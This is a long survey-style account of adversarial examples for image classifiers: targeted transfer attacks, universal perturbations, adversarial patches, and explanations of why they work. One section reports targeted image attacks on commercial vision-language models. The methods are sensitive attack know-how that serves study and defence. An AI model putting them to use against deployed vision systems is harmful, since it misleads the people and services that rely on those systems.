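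*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference that had separate tracks for untargeted and targeted attacks. The team that won both tracks attacked several networks at once, combining their logits instead of their probabilities. It also added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next so that the attack doesn't fit the surrogate networks too closely.

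### Attacks that stopped too early

Over the next few years researchers came to see targeted transfer as extremely difficult, and the best results came from attacks that trained extra models for every target label. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that much simpler attacks had failed largely because they stopped too soon. Most targeted attacks ran for 20 iterations or fewer, like untargeted attacks, but targeted transfer keeps improving long after untargeted transfer levels off.

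Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 iterations. They also randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient, an existing technique that keeps the perturbation from depending on details of the surrogate. Without this step, momentum and gradient smoothing made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the target's logit, $-Z(x')_t$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that logit shrinks toward 0 as the target's probability approaches 1, and is only −0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the new loss is always −1, so the attack can keep improving.

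The vanishing gradient is probably not the full explanation. The attack rescales each gradient to the same total size and then uses only its sign, so shrinking alone would not change the steps unless the gradient became too small for the computer to represent. The direction of the gradient also differs between the two losses. Cross-entropy raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the surrogate's highest-scoring other classes, which may not be the victim's, while the logit loss only raises the target's score.

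*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) later found that, in attacks using several surrogates, cross-entropy could beat the plain logit loss if the logits were divided by 5 before the softmax. If the target's logit is 10 higher than that of its only rival, the division lowers the target's probability from 0.99995 to 0.88, which leaves the attack more room to reduce the loss.

Zhao and colleagues tested 1,000 images with preassigned target labels and an L-infinity budget of 16 out of 255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted success rates were:

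| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit loss, 20 | Logit loss, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

The two losses give similar results at 20 iterations and differ only when the attack runs longer. Stopping early can even reverse a ranking. In a test with several surrogates that resembled the victim, a third loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 iterations (56.8% to 51.6%) but trailed it after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%).

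The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. Other networks assigned the target label to at most 13.2% of the examples built on VGG-16 with the logit loss, and to at most 5.3% of those built on Inception v3.

The choice of target also affected which loss worked better. When the target was the label the network ranked second for the original image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked label, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%. Testing only the easiest targets would therefore have made cross-entropy look like the better loss overall.

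Zhao and colleagues tested the logit attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, using 100 images. The target label appeared anywhere in the returned list of up to ten labels for 18% of the images, which counted as targeted success. The attack removed the true label from the list entirely for 51%, which counted as untargeted success. These criteria make the gap between the two success rates smaller than it would be if only the top label counted. The 51% comes from images built to reach a target, so an attack designed only to cause errors might have done better.

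### What has to be shared

When Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation budget and started from random noise, the attack produced patterns that people could recognise as the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks learn and that people also understand, whereas untargeted transfer can use patterns that mean nothing to people. This would explain why a smaller budget lowers targeted success. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, reducing the budget from 16 to 8 cut the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5%. With four ResNets as surrogates, success fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%.

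*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) turns a similar idea into a theorem. It assumes an ideal classifier that responds only to what an image shows, treats real classifiers as approximations to it, and derives a lower bound on the probability that a targeted example transfers. The bound applies only if the ideal classifier would give the altered image the target label. But such an image arguably does show the target class, in which case the victim model has made no mistake and the image is no longer an adversarial example.

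### How far the gap has closed

Averages can still make targeted transfer look more reliable than it is. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated, for each starting image, how often a targeted example made from it would transfer. The mean rate was 0.02, and no image exceeded 0.6.

Better optimisation has since raised targeted transfer rates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) took finished adversarial examples and adjusted them further using the surrogate's internal features. For examples built with cross-entropy on DenseNet-121, targeted success on VGG-16 rose from 11.3% to 50.3%. For those built on ResNet-50, targeted success on Inception v3 rose from 3.9% to 13.6%.

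Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks for both goals under the same budget of 16 out of 255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The highest average for targeted attacks among those that transform the input image belonged to L2T, which learns which transformations to apply at each iteration:

| Victim | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
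|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Inception v3 | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Visformer (a vision transformer) | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| An adversarially trained network | 48.6% | 0.2% |

Inception v3 gave the chosen label for 79.4% of images here, compared with only 9.4% when Zhao and colleagues attacked it from the same surrogate. The set-ups differ in details such as image size, but that can hardly account for the whole difference. In the Visformer row, the targeted success rate is higher than the untargeted one, even though every image that reaches a chosen wrong label is also an error. This is because Wang and colleagues gave the targeted attacks 300 iterations and the untargeted ones 10, so the untargeted rates in the table are lower than an untargeted attack could achieve.

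L2T began as an untargeted attack, but it averaged 56.6% over all models, against 41.3% for Everywhere, the method Wang and colleagues call the state of the art for targeted transfer.

Untargeted and targeted success rates still differ most on the adversarially trained network. Even the weakest untargeted attacks scored about 40% on it, so most of the 48.6% untargeted score is probably the network's ordinary error rate, which adds nothing to a targeted score. However, an attack called OPS reached the target 45.2% of the time on this network, but only 19.7% of the time on the undefended VGG-16.

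### When the output is a sentence

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs the chosen label $t$. Models that transcribe speech or describe pictures have no fixed list of labels, so researchers must decide how much of the output sentence the attacker has to control for the attack to count as successful.

The strictest target an attacker can choose is the exact wording of a transcription. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) calls such attacks "very targeted", because even five-word English transcriptions allow about 10²⁶ possibilities, compared with ten labels on CIFAR-10. It hypothesises that more precise targets transfer less often, which would explain why targeted attacks on speech recognisers rarely carry over to other models.

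Attacks on models that describe images usually have a looser goal than an exact label. The attacker picks a subject or a reference caption, and the attack succeeds if the description comes close to it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows an altered picture of a panda that three commercial models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 families, all described as a dog. In another example, the target for a picture of a bird was a cutting tool, and the descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. Whether that counts as a success depends on how strict the scoring is.

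*DarkLLM* (2026) measured targeted captioning on several commercial and open models. An existing method, M-Attack, succeeded on 66% of images with GPT-4.1, 65% with GPT-4o, 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% with Gemini 3 Flash and 34% with GPT-5-mini. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) cites an attack paper whose title claims a much higher rate, over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Such figures can't show which attack is stronger unless the tests used the same images, budget and scoring rule.

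*SGHA-Attack* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison of the two goals because it reports a "fool" rate and a "target" rate for the same images. When the attack only matched the image to the target text, it fooled LLaVA, an open model, on 67.7% of images but reached the target on 27.6%. The full method, which also matches the surrogate's internal features to those of the target, raised these rates to 99.6% and 96.4%. On BLIP-2, another open model, it raised the fool rate from 93.5% to 99.4% and the target rate from 70.6% to 94.7%.

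*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the similarity between image and caption, measured by a separate model, falls below a threshold. Its attack succeeded on about 67% of images with both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Because the result depends on the threshold, the paper also averages success over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40.

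*On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Zhao and colleagues, instead alters both an image and its caption and asks the victim model whether they match. Its best attack succeeded on 72.4% of pairs with GPT-4.1 mini and 49.5% with GPT-5 mini. An attack can pass this test without making the model describe anything in particular, so comparing the 49.5% with M-Attack's 34% on GPT-5 mini doesn't show how much harder a chosen target is.

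## 2016–2018: one perturbation that works on most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead computed a single faint pattern for each of six ImageNet networks. Adding the pattern to photographs changed the network's label for 78–94% of them, including photographs not used to compute it. An attacker can therefore attack a new image by adding the pattern, without further calculation or access to the network.

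### The definition and the fooling ratio

Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label a classifier gives image $x$. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

1. $\|v\|_p \le \xi$
2. $P\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta$ for images $x$ drawn from the kind the classifier normally handles

Here $\xi$ is the perturbation budget and $\delta$ is the largest share of images whose labels the perturbation may leave unchanged. With $\delta = 0.2$, the perturbation has to change the label of at least 80% of images. The definition doesn't fix either value, so whether a perturbation counts as universal depends on the values researchers choose.

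The left side of the second condition is the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. It counts changes from the network's earlier label, whether or not that label was correct, so it isn't the same as an error rate. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly, and a perturbation changes 62 of the correct labels and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. If 3 of those 18 change to the true label, the fooling ratio is 80%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 11%.

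### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm needs a set of sample images and white-box access to the network. It works as follows:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next sample image $x_i$. If $x_i + v$ already gets a different label from $x_i$, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label of $x_i + v$.
4. Add this push to $v$. If the result exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
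5. After going through all the images, compute the fooling ratio on the sample. Stop if it exceeds $1-\delta$. Otherwise go through the images again.

Under L2, the fourth step shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\xi$. Under L-infinity, it sets every value above $\xi$ to $\xi$ and every value below $-\xi$ to $-\xi$.

Suppose there are two pixels and three images. Image A changes its label once $v_1$ reaches 0.6, image B once $v_2$ reaches 0.6, and image C once $v_1 + v_2$ reaches 1.1. The push for A gives $v$ = (0.6, 0), and adding the push for B gives (0.6, 0.6), which also fools C. This perturbation has length 0.85, so with an L2 budget of 0.8 the algorithm would have to shrink it to about (0.57, 0.57), which fools only C. This shrinking, the fourth step, can undo earlier successes, which is one reason to go through the images several times.

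The algorithm looks for any perturbation that meets both conditions, not the smallest one. Its result also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five times for GoogLeNet and got five patterns that looked alike but were nearly at right angles (normalised inner products of at most 0.1).

### Six networks and 50,000 photographs

The researchers computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, about ten per label, and tested it on the 50,000 validation photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they limited the perturbation's norm to 2,000 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. The average photograph has an L2 norm of about 50,000 and an L-infinity norm of about 250, so both limits are about 4% of the photograph's norm. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour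 image, changes each value by about 5 steps.

| Fooling ratio on validation photographs | L2, budget 2,000 | L-infinity, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These ratios are within 2.4 percentage points of those on the photographs used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations work almost as well on new images. The ranking of the networks depends on the norm, with VGG-16 the easiest to fool under L2 and the second hardest under L-infinity.

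Much smaller samples also worked, though less well. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per label, fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. Akhtar and Mian report that about 2,000 photographs are enough for a fooling ratio of 50%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each network's L-infinity perturbation to photographs for the other five networks. Each column below follows one perturbation, and each row gives the fooling ratios on one network:

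| Tested on | From CaffeNet | From VGG-F | From VGG-16 | From VGG-19 | From GoogLeNet | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 71.8% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| VGG-F | 74.0% | 93.7% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 39.9% | 42.1% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 47.0% |
| VGG-19 | 39.9% | 42.1% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 47.7% | 48.4% | 56.5% | 53.6% | 78.9% | 50.5% |
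| ResNet-152 | 48.0% | 47.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

Every perturbation changed at least 39% of labels on every other network, and transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks. The table counts any changed label, so it doesn't show whether two networks gave the same wrong label.

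The researchers examined the wrong labels that GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images. They drew a graph with one point per label and an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if most images of class $i$ were misclassified as $j$. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to a single label. The algorithm doesn't target particular labels, yet most fooled images ended up in a few dominant ones. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many images. They didn't measure the size of the regions.

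The original fooling ratios were well below what an attacker can achieve. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) collected later results at the same L-infinity budget. The best method raised the ratio on VGG-16 from 78.3% to 97.4%, and a version that used none of the original training photographs still reached 89.5%. The original algorithm is weaker partly because it handles one image at a time and relies on DeepFool, which is slow. The smallest perturbation for one image also isn't the most useful one for the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant by Dai and Shu that instead picks the perturbation most similar in direction to the previous one, which raised the fooling ratio by 9%.

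### Retraining on universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to protect VGG-F by fine-tuning it. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network, then trained it for five more passes through the training set, adding one of the ten to each photograph with a probability of one half. For each photograph, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest strength that fooled the network.

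They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, which tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network with ten new perturbations, the ratio rose to 80.0%, and further rounds generally did not bring it below 76.2%. Fine-tuning also slightly increased the network's errors on unaltered photographs. Zhang and colleagues think that training on a fixed set of perturbations mainly protects the network against those perturbations.

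### A limit on the attacker, not another kind of wrong answer

The four goals that Papernot and colleagues named all describe the output the attacker wants. The term "universal" instead refers to a limit on the perturbation. The attacker must choose a single perturbation before seeing the image, while other attackers can choose a new one for each image. In both cases, the attacker may want any wrong label (untargeted) or a particular one (targeted).

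In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with all four combinations of targeted or untargeted and per-image or universal perturbations, each with an L-infinity budget of 10. They trained a second network, the generator, to output the perturbations. Its input was the photograph for per-image attacks and one fixed pattern of random noise for universal attacks, so a universal attack used the same perturbation on every photograph.

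| | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| A new perturbation $\delta_x$ for each image | label$(x+\delta_x) \neq$ label$(x)$: 98.3% | label$(x+\delta_x) = t$: 89.1% |
| One perturbation $v$ for all images | label$(x+v) \neq$ label$(x)$: 82.7% | label$(x+v) = t$: 52.0% |

The figures in the right-hand column are averages over ten randomly chosen target labels. Using a single perturbation for all images lowered the attacker's success rate by about 16 percentage points when any wrong label would do and 37 when the label was fixed. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used different loss functions for the two universal attacks. Targeted universal attacks have since become a research topic, and Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested both untargeted and targeted universal perturbations in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations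 in Image Classification*.

Some later classifications of attacks separate the output the attacker wants from the inputs on which the perturbation has to work. *The Attack Generator* (2019) uses "specificity" for the first and "perturbation scope" for the second. It also has an intermediate scope, "contextual", for a fixed perturbation that only has to work in certain situations. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) likewise lists universal perturbations under scope.

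### The price of using one pattern for everything

An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each image could also use the universal one on every image, so with ideal attacks the per-image fooling ratio is never lower than the universal ratio at the same budget. On VGG-16, however, Poursaeed and colleagues report 80.8% for their per-image attack and 83.7% for their universal one, so their per-image generator must have missed perturbations that exist.

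The universal perturbation's L2 budget of 2,000 is roughly 20 to 40 times the smallest perturbation that fools an ImageNet network on a single typical photograph. The higher figure comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' estimate that random noise needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on such a photograph. Their formula multiplies the smallest per-image perturbation by the square root of the number of values in the image, which is about 388, so the smallest perturbation is about 50. The lower figure comes from DeepFool's results on GoogLeNet, where the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's norm.

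Under L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of about one brightness step, a tenth of the universal budget, to cause any wrong label on Inception v3. Goodfellow and colleagues had also changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a budget of about one step. These comparisons probably overstate how much larger a universal perturbation has to be, because the universal algorithm doesn't search for the smallest one. But they also ignore the images that a universal perturbation misses, which would widen the gap.

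### Why one pattern can fool so many images

Two years before the first universal perturbation, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial perturbations "generalize across different clean examples", because the direction of the perturbation matters more than the input it is added to. They presented this as a consequence of their linear explanation of adversarial examples. Their experiments tested whether adversarial examples also fool other networks, but did not test whether a perturbation made for one image works on others.

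If the classes are equally common, one perturbation can fool a two-label linear classifier on at most half of the images, because it shifts every image's score by the same amount. A step that lowers the score by 2 takes an image from +1 to −1 and changes its label, but it takes an image at −1 to −3, further inside its own region. To fool the classifier on the rest, the attacker would also need the negative of the perturbation.

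With more labels the limit is less strict. A large enough push towards one label changes the label of every image except those that already have it, which is 90% of images with ten equally common labels and 99.9% with a thousand. This may also be why a few labels dominate, since an attacker limited to one direction benefits from choosing one that moves most images to the same label. Poursaeed and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a universal perturbation under L2 that contained a bird-like shape.

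Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the stronger reading of the remark on CaffeNet, though they didn't mention the remark. They used DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method to compute a perturbation for one random photograph, then added it to the validation photographs. At an L2 norm of 2,000, it fooled the network far less often than the universal perturbation, which had a fooling rate of 85%. A perturbation computed for one image therefore doesn't generalise well enough, and the attacker has to build it from many images.

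#### Boundaries that face the same way

For each validation image, the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ points toward the nearest decision boundary. If these directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would be about as large as random noise, with a norm of 20,000 instead of 2,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore suspected that boundaries near different images face in related directions.

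To check, they collected the directions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fell faster for CaffeNet than for random directions, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the collection. They then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new photographs, against 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The shared directions therefore explain some of the 85% fooling rate but leave most of it unexplained. The researchers attribute the rest to the algorithm, which picks a particular direction in this space instead of a random one.

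#### Boundaries that curve the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea of shared directions into a theorem. Suppose the boundaries are flat near the images, each image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and the directions to the boundaries all lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. Then some vector of length at most

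$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, either when the attacker adds it or when the attacker subtracts it. For a linear classifier with 1,000 labels, $m$ is 999. With δ = 0.2 the limit is 260 times the distance to the boundary, while the universal perturbations for real networks were about 20 to 40 times that distance. Deep networks also usually need a larger $m$ than the number of labels, which makes the limit looser still. Flat boundaries therefore can't fully explain why universal perturbations are so small.

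Curved decision boundaries can make universal perturbations smaller. If an image lies 1 unit from a flat boundary, a step parallel to the boundary never crosses it. If the image lies inside a disc of radius 5, 1 unit from the edge, it is 4 units from the centre, and a step at right angles to the direction of the nearest edge leaves the disc after √(25 − 16) = 3 units. With a radius of 50, the step has to be about 10 units long. So if the boundary curves tightly around many images along the same direction, a fairly small step in that direction will move all of them out of their regions.

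The second theorem in the 2017 analysis covers this case. If the boundary has curvature of at least $\kappa$ around nearly all images, along most directions in a shared space of $m$ dimensions, then a universal perturbation exists with length at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

For $m$ = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is 5.3 times the distance to the boundary when κ = 0.1 and 31 times when κ = 0.01. The share of images fooled is at least 1 − δ minus a small allowance for directions in the space that lack the curvature.

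To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the directions along which LeNet's boundaries curve most on average. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as their original algorithm, which needs at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of directions towards the boundary, which ignores curvature, fooled the network on far fewer images.

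This is stronger evidence than the 38% result, but it comes from a small network with ten labels. The perturbations were one fifth as large as the random noise needed to fool that network on most images, compared with one tenth for the universal perturbations on ImageNet. For ImageNet, the researchers show only slices through the boundaries. CaffeNet's boundaries curve strongly along a universal perturbation and are almost flat along random directions.

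The space of curved directions would also explain two earlier results. It contains many very different perturbations, so a network that learns to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to others, as in the fine-tuning experiment. Different networks also seem to share part of the space. Directions computed on CaffeNet mostly showed the same kind of curvature on VGG-16, which could be why the perturbations transfer between networks.

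#### Disturbing the early layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made universal perturbations without using labels or decision boundaries at all. They chose one hidden layer of a network, with output $f_i(x)$, and looked for the perturbation that changes this output the most. For a small perturbation $v$, the change is approximately $J_i(x)\,v$, where $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. To make the perturbation universal, they added up the changes over a batch of images:

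$$\max_v \sum_{x} \|J_i(x)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{such that } \|v\|_\infty = 10$$

The solution is called a singular vector of the Jacobians. Storing the full table for 64 images and one VGG-19 layer would take about 30 terabytes, so Khrulkov and Oseledets used a power method, which starts from some vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobians and their transposes, and rescales it. Each multiplication takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require the whole table.

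With 64 images, the new method's best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the validation photographs, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images, they still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. The original algorithm reached about 20% with 128 images and took ten minutes, compared with about one minute for the new method. But the new method levelled off at roughly 63% on VGG-19, while the original algorithm reached 77.8% with 10,000 images.

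Perturbations computed from layers near the input worked best. On ResNet-50, the first layer's perturbation fooled the network on 44% of photographs, and those from deeper layers on about 35%. The patterns looked like dense edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they ruin the edge detection done by the early layers of most image networks. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47%, in each case more than the network's own perturbation did, which fits this idea.

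The size of the disturbance doesn't predict the fooling ratio well. One VGG-16 layer had a singular value more than five times another's (6,283 against 1,166) but a slightly lower fooling ratio (50% against 52%). The wrong labels also tended to have low confidence. ResNet-50 was 94.2% confident that one photograph showed mashed potato, and after the attack it labeled the photograph "stole" with 21.7% confidence.

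#### A pattern that the network can recognise

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) used correlations to measure whether the image or the perturbation has more influence on the network's output. Universal perturbations dominated the images, which acted almost like noise. Per-image perturbations had little effect of their own and depended on the image they were made for. On this account, which does not rely on the shape of the decision boundaries, a universal perturbation works on most images because it contains features that the network recognises whatever image it is added to.

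The feature and curvature explanations may be compatible, because the directions along which the boundary curves sharply could be the ones the network uses to recognise classes. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2018 analysis by Jetley and others found classifiers' accuracy and vulnerability to be linked in this way. The feature explanation has more direct support when the attacker picks the label. For example, people can see a pattern that looks like a sea lion in a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion".

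## 2017–2026: universal perturbations with a chosen label, and defences against them

An attacker can combine the targeted and universal goals by looking for a single perturbation that makes a network give nearly every image the same chosen label. At the end of 2017, two groups worked on this, one with no limit on how visible the change could be and the other with a limit.

### A sticker that makes a banana a toaster

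Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a picture that an attacker can print as a sticker and place anywhere in a scene. The sticker completely replaces a small part of the image and leaves the rest alone. To find it, they maximised

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau,\,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(t \mid A(p, x, l, \tau)\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a random photograph, $l$ a random position and $\tau$ a random rotation and scaling. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. Averaging over photographs makes the patch work across different backgrounds. Averaging over positions and transformations also keeps it working when the camera moves.

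In their demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker also on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues also tested patches of different sizes, each on 400 random photographs. They trained some patches on one network, some on five ImageNet networks together, and some on four networks, testing these last patches on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which worked much less well than the patches. The control matters because a photograph containing a toaster arguably deserves the label "toaster". They think the patches exploit the fact that ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. In their view, the network has to learn which item stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

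A patch is easier to see than a small perturbation, and it also changes the image much more. If a patch covers 10% of a 224-by-224 colour photograph and changes each value there by 100 brightness steps, its L2 norm is about 12,000, six times the L2 budget for the original universal perturbations. The patch also hides whatever was behind it, so the same patch changes the pixels of each photograph differently. Brown and colleagues warn that defences against small perturbations may therefore not help against patches.

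One earlier untargeted attack fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel in each, or 0.1% of the image. A patch that forces a chosen label on an unseen network, wherever it is placed in the image, has to be much larger. On a commercial phone app, the printed sticker worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### The same demand within a small budget

The definition of a universal perturbation needs one change to cover a chosen label. Instead of changing most labels, the perturbation $v$ has to turn most of them into $t$:

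$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\left(\hat{k}(x+v) = t\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

*Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) calls a universal perturbation with a chosen label a targeted universal perturbation. It builds the perturbation image by image, as the original algorithm does, but aims each update at the target class's decision boundary.

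Poursaeed and colleagues averaged 52.0% with their generator, but some target labels did much better, such as "soccer ball" at 74.1% and "finch" at 61.8%. They claimed to be the first to present effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet, but the concurrent *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) also showed targeted examples on that dataset.

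Using one perturbation for all images reduced success much less in another of Poursaeed and colleagues' experiments, which attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The target was a complete map of labels, and they measured the share of pixels that received the intended label. At an L-infinity budget of 10, a universal perturbation reached 92.1% and per-image perturbations reached 96.3%. This measure counts partial success, unlike a check of whether a classifier outputs the target label. Street scenes also resemble one another much more than ImageNet photographs do, which may make it easier to reuse one pattern.

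*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) describes an algorithm that doesn't require training a generator. It visits the sample images in random order. If an image with the current perturbation isn't classified as the target label $t$, the algorithm takes one fast gradient sign step towards $t$. It keeps the step only if the image is then classified as $t$, and shrinks the total perturbation back to the budget. An image far from the target's region therefore doesn't change the perturbation until updates from other images bring it within one step of $t$.

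The targeted attack used an L2 budget of 3,000 on ImageNet, compared with 2,000 for the original untargeted algorithm. Its success rate on new photographs ranged from 29.0% for "broccoli" on VGG-16 to 74.4% for "stone wall" on ResNet-50. Raising the budget to 4,000 brought the range to 59–91%, while random perturbations stayed below 1%. The untargeted algorithm had fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of photographs with its smaller budget. The algorithms differ, so the target label may not account for the whole gap in success rates.

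*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* gives the closest comparison. It reports both scores for the same "sea lion" perturbations, and a fooling ratio for untargeted perturbations made with a similar method, all at an L-infinity budget of 10:

| Network | Untargeted perturbation: fooling ratio | "Sea lion" perturbation: fooling ratio | "Sea lion" perturbation: targeted success rate |
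|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.2% | 90.5% | 49.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.9% | 73.0% | 58.4% |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 93.5% | 82.8% |
| VGG-19 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.1% | 81.3% | 70.6% |

Requiring the label "sea lion" lowers the attacker's success rate by 12 to 47 percentage points compared with the untargeted method, which can settle on whichever label is easiest to reach. On AlexNet, about four in ten photographs lost their original label but were classified as something other than "sea lion". Reporting only the fooling ratio for these perturbations would make AlexNet look almost as easy to control as VGG-16.

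Which loss function is better also depends on the score. The loss used for the table raises the target's logit until it exceeds the others by a set margin, without lowering the others. A variant that also lowers the highest of the other logits had a lower fooling ratio on all five networks, but a higher targeted success rate on three of them.

In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2021), Hashemi, Bär and colleagues trained a generator with an extra loss term that disturbs the network's first layer, where different networks respond most alike. Their untargeted perturbations had an average fooling ratio of 93.36% on three networks, while their targeted ones reached 66.57% over ten random target labels. They present this as a clear gain over Poursaeed and colleagues' 52.0%. But their pictured examples attack VGG-16, and the 52.0% is for Inception v3.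 The method behind the "sea lion" table reached only 53.4% on Inception v3, so part of the gain may come from attacking an easier network.

### A pattern that outweighs the photograph

The "sea lion" experiments grew out of the finding that universal perturbations dominate the images they are added to. To measure this, the researchers fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then calculated how strongly the 1,000 logits for each part correlated with those for the sum. To check the measure, they summed each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the sum's.

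When a targeted universal perturbation was added to an image, the network's logits for the sum followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the image did, but by a smaller margin.

If images act only as background noise to the perturbation, the attacker shouldn't need the network's own training images. The researchers tested this by computing perturbations from three other photo collections, and the success rates were close to those with ImageNet photographs. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of background still matters.

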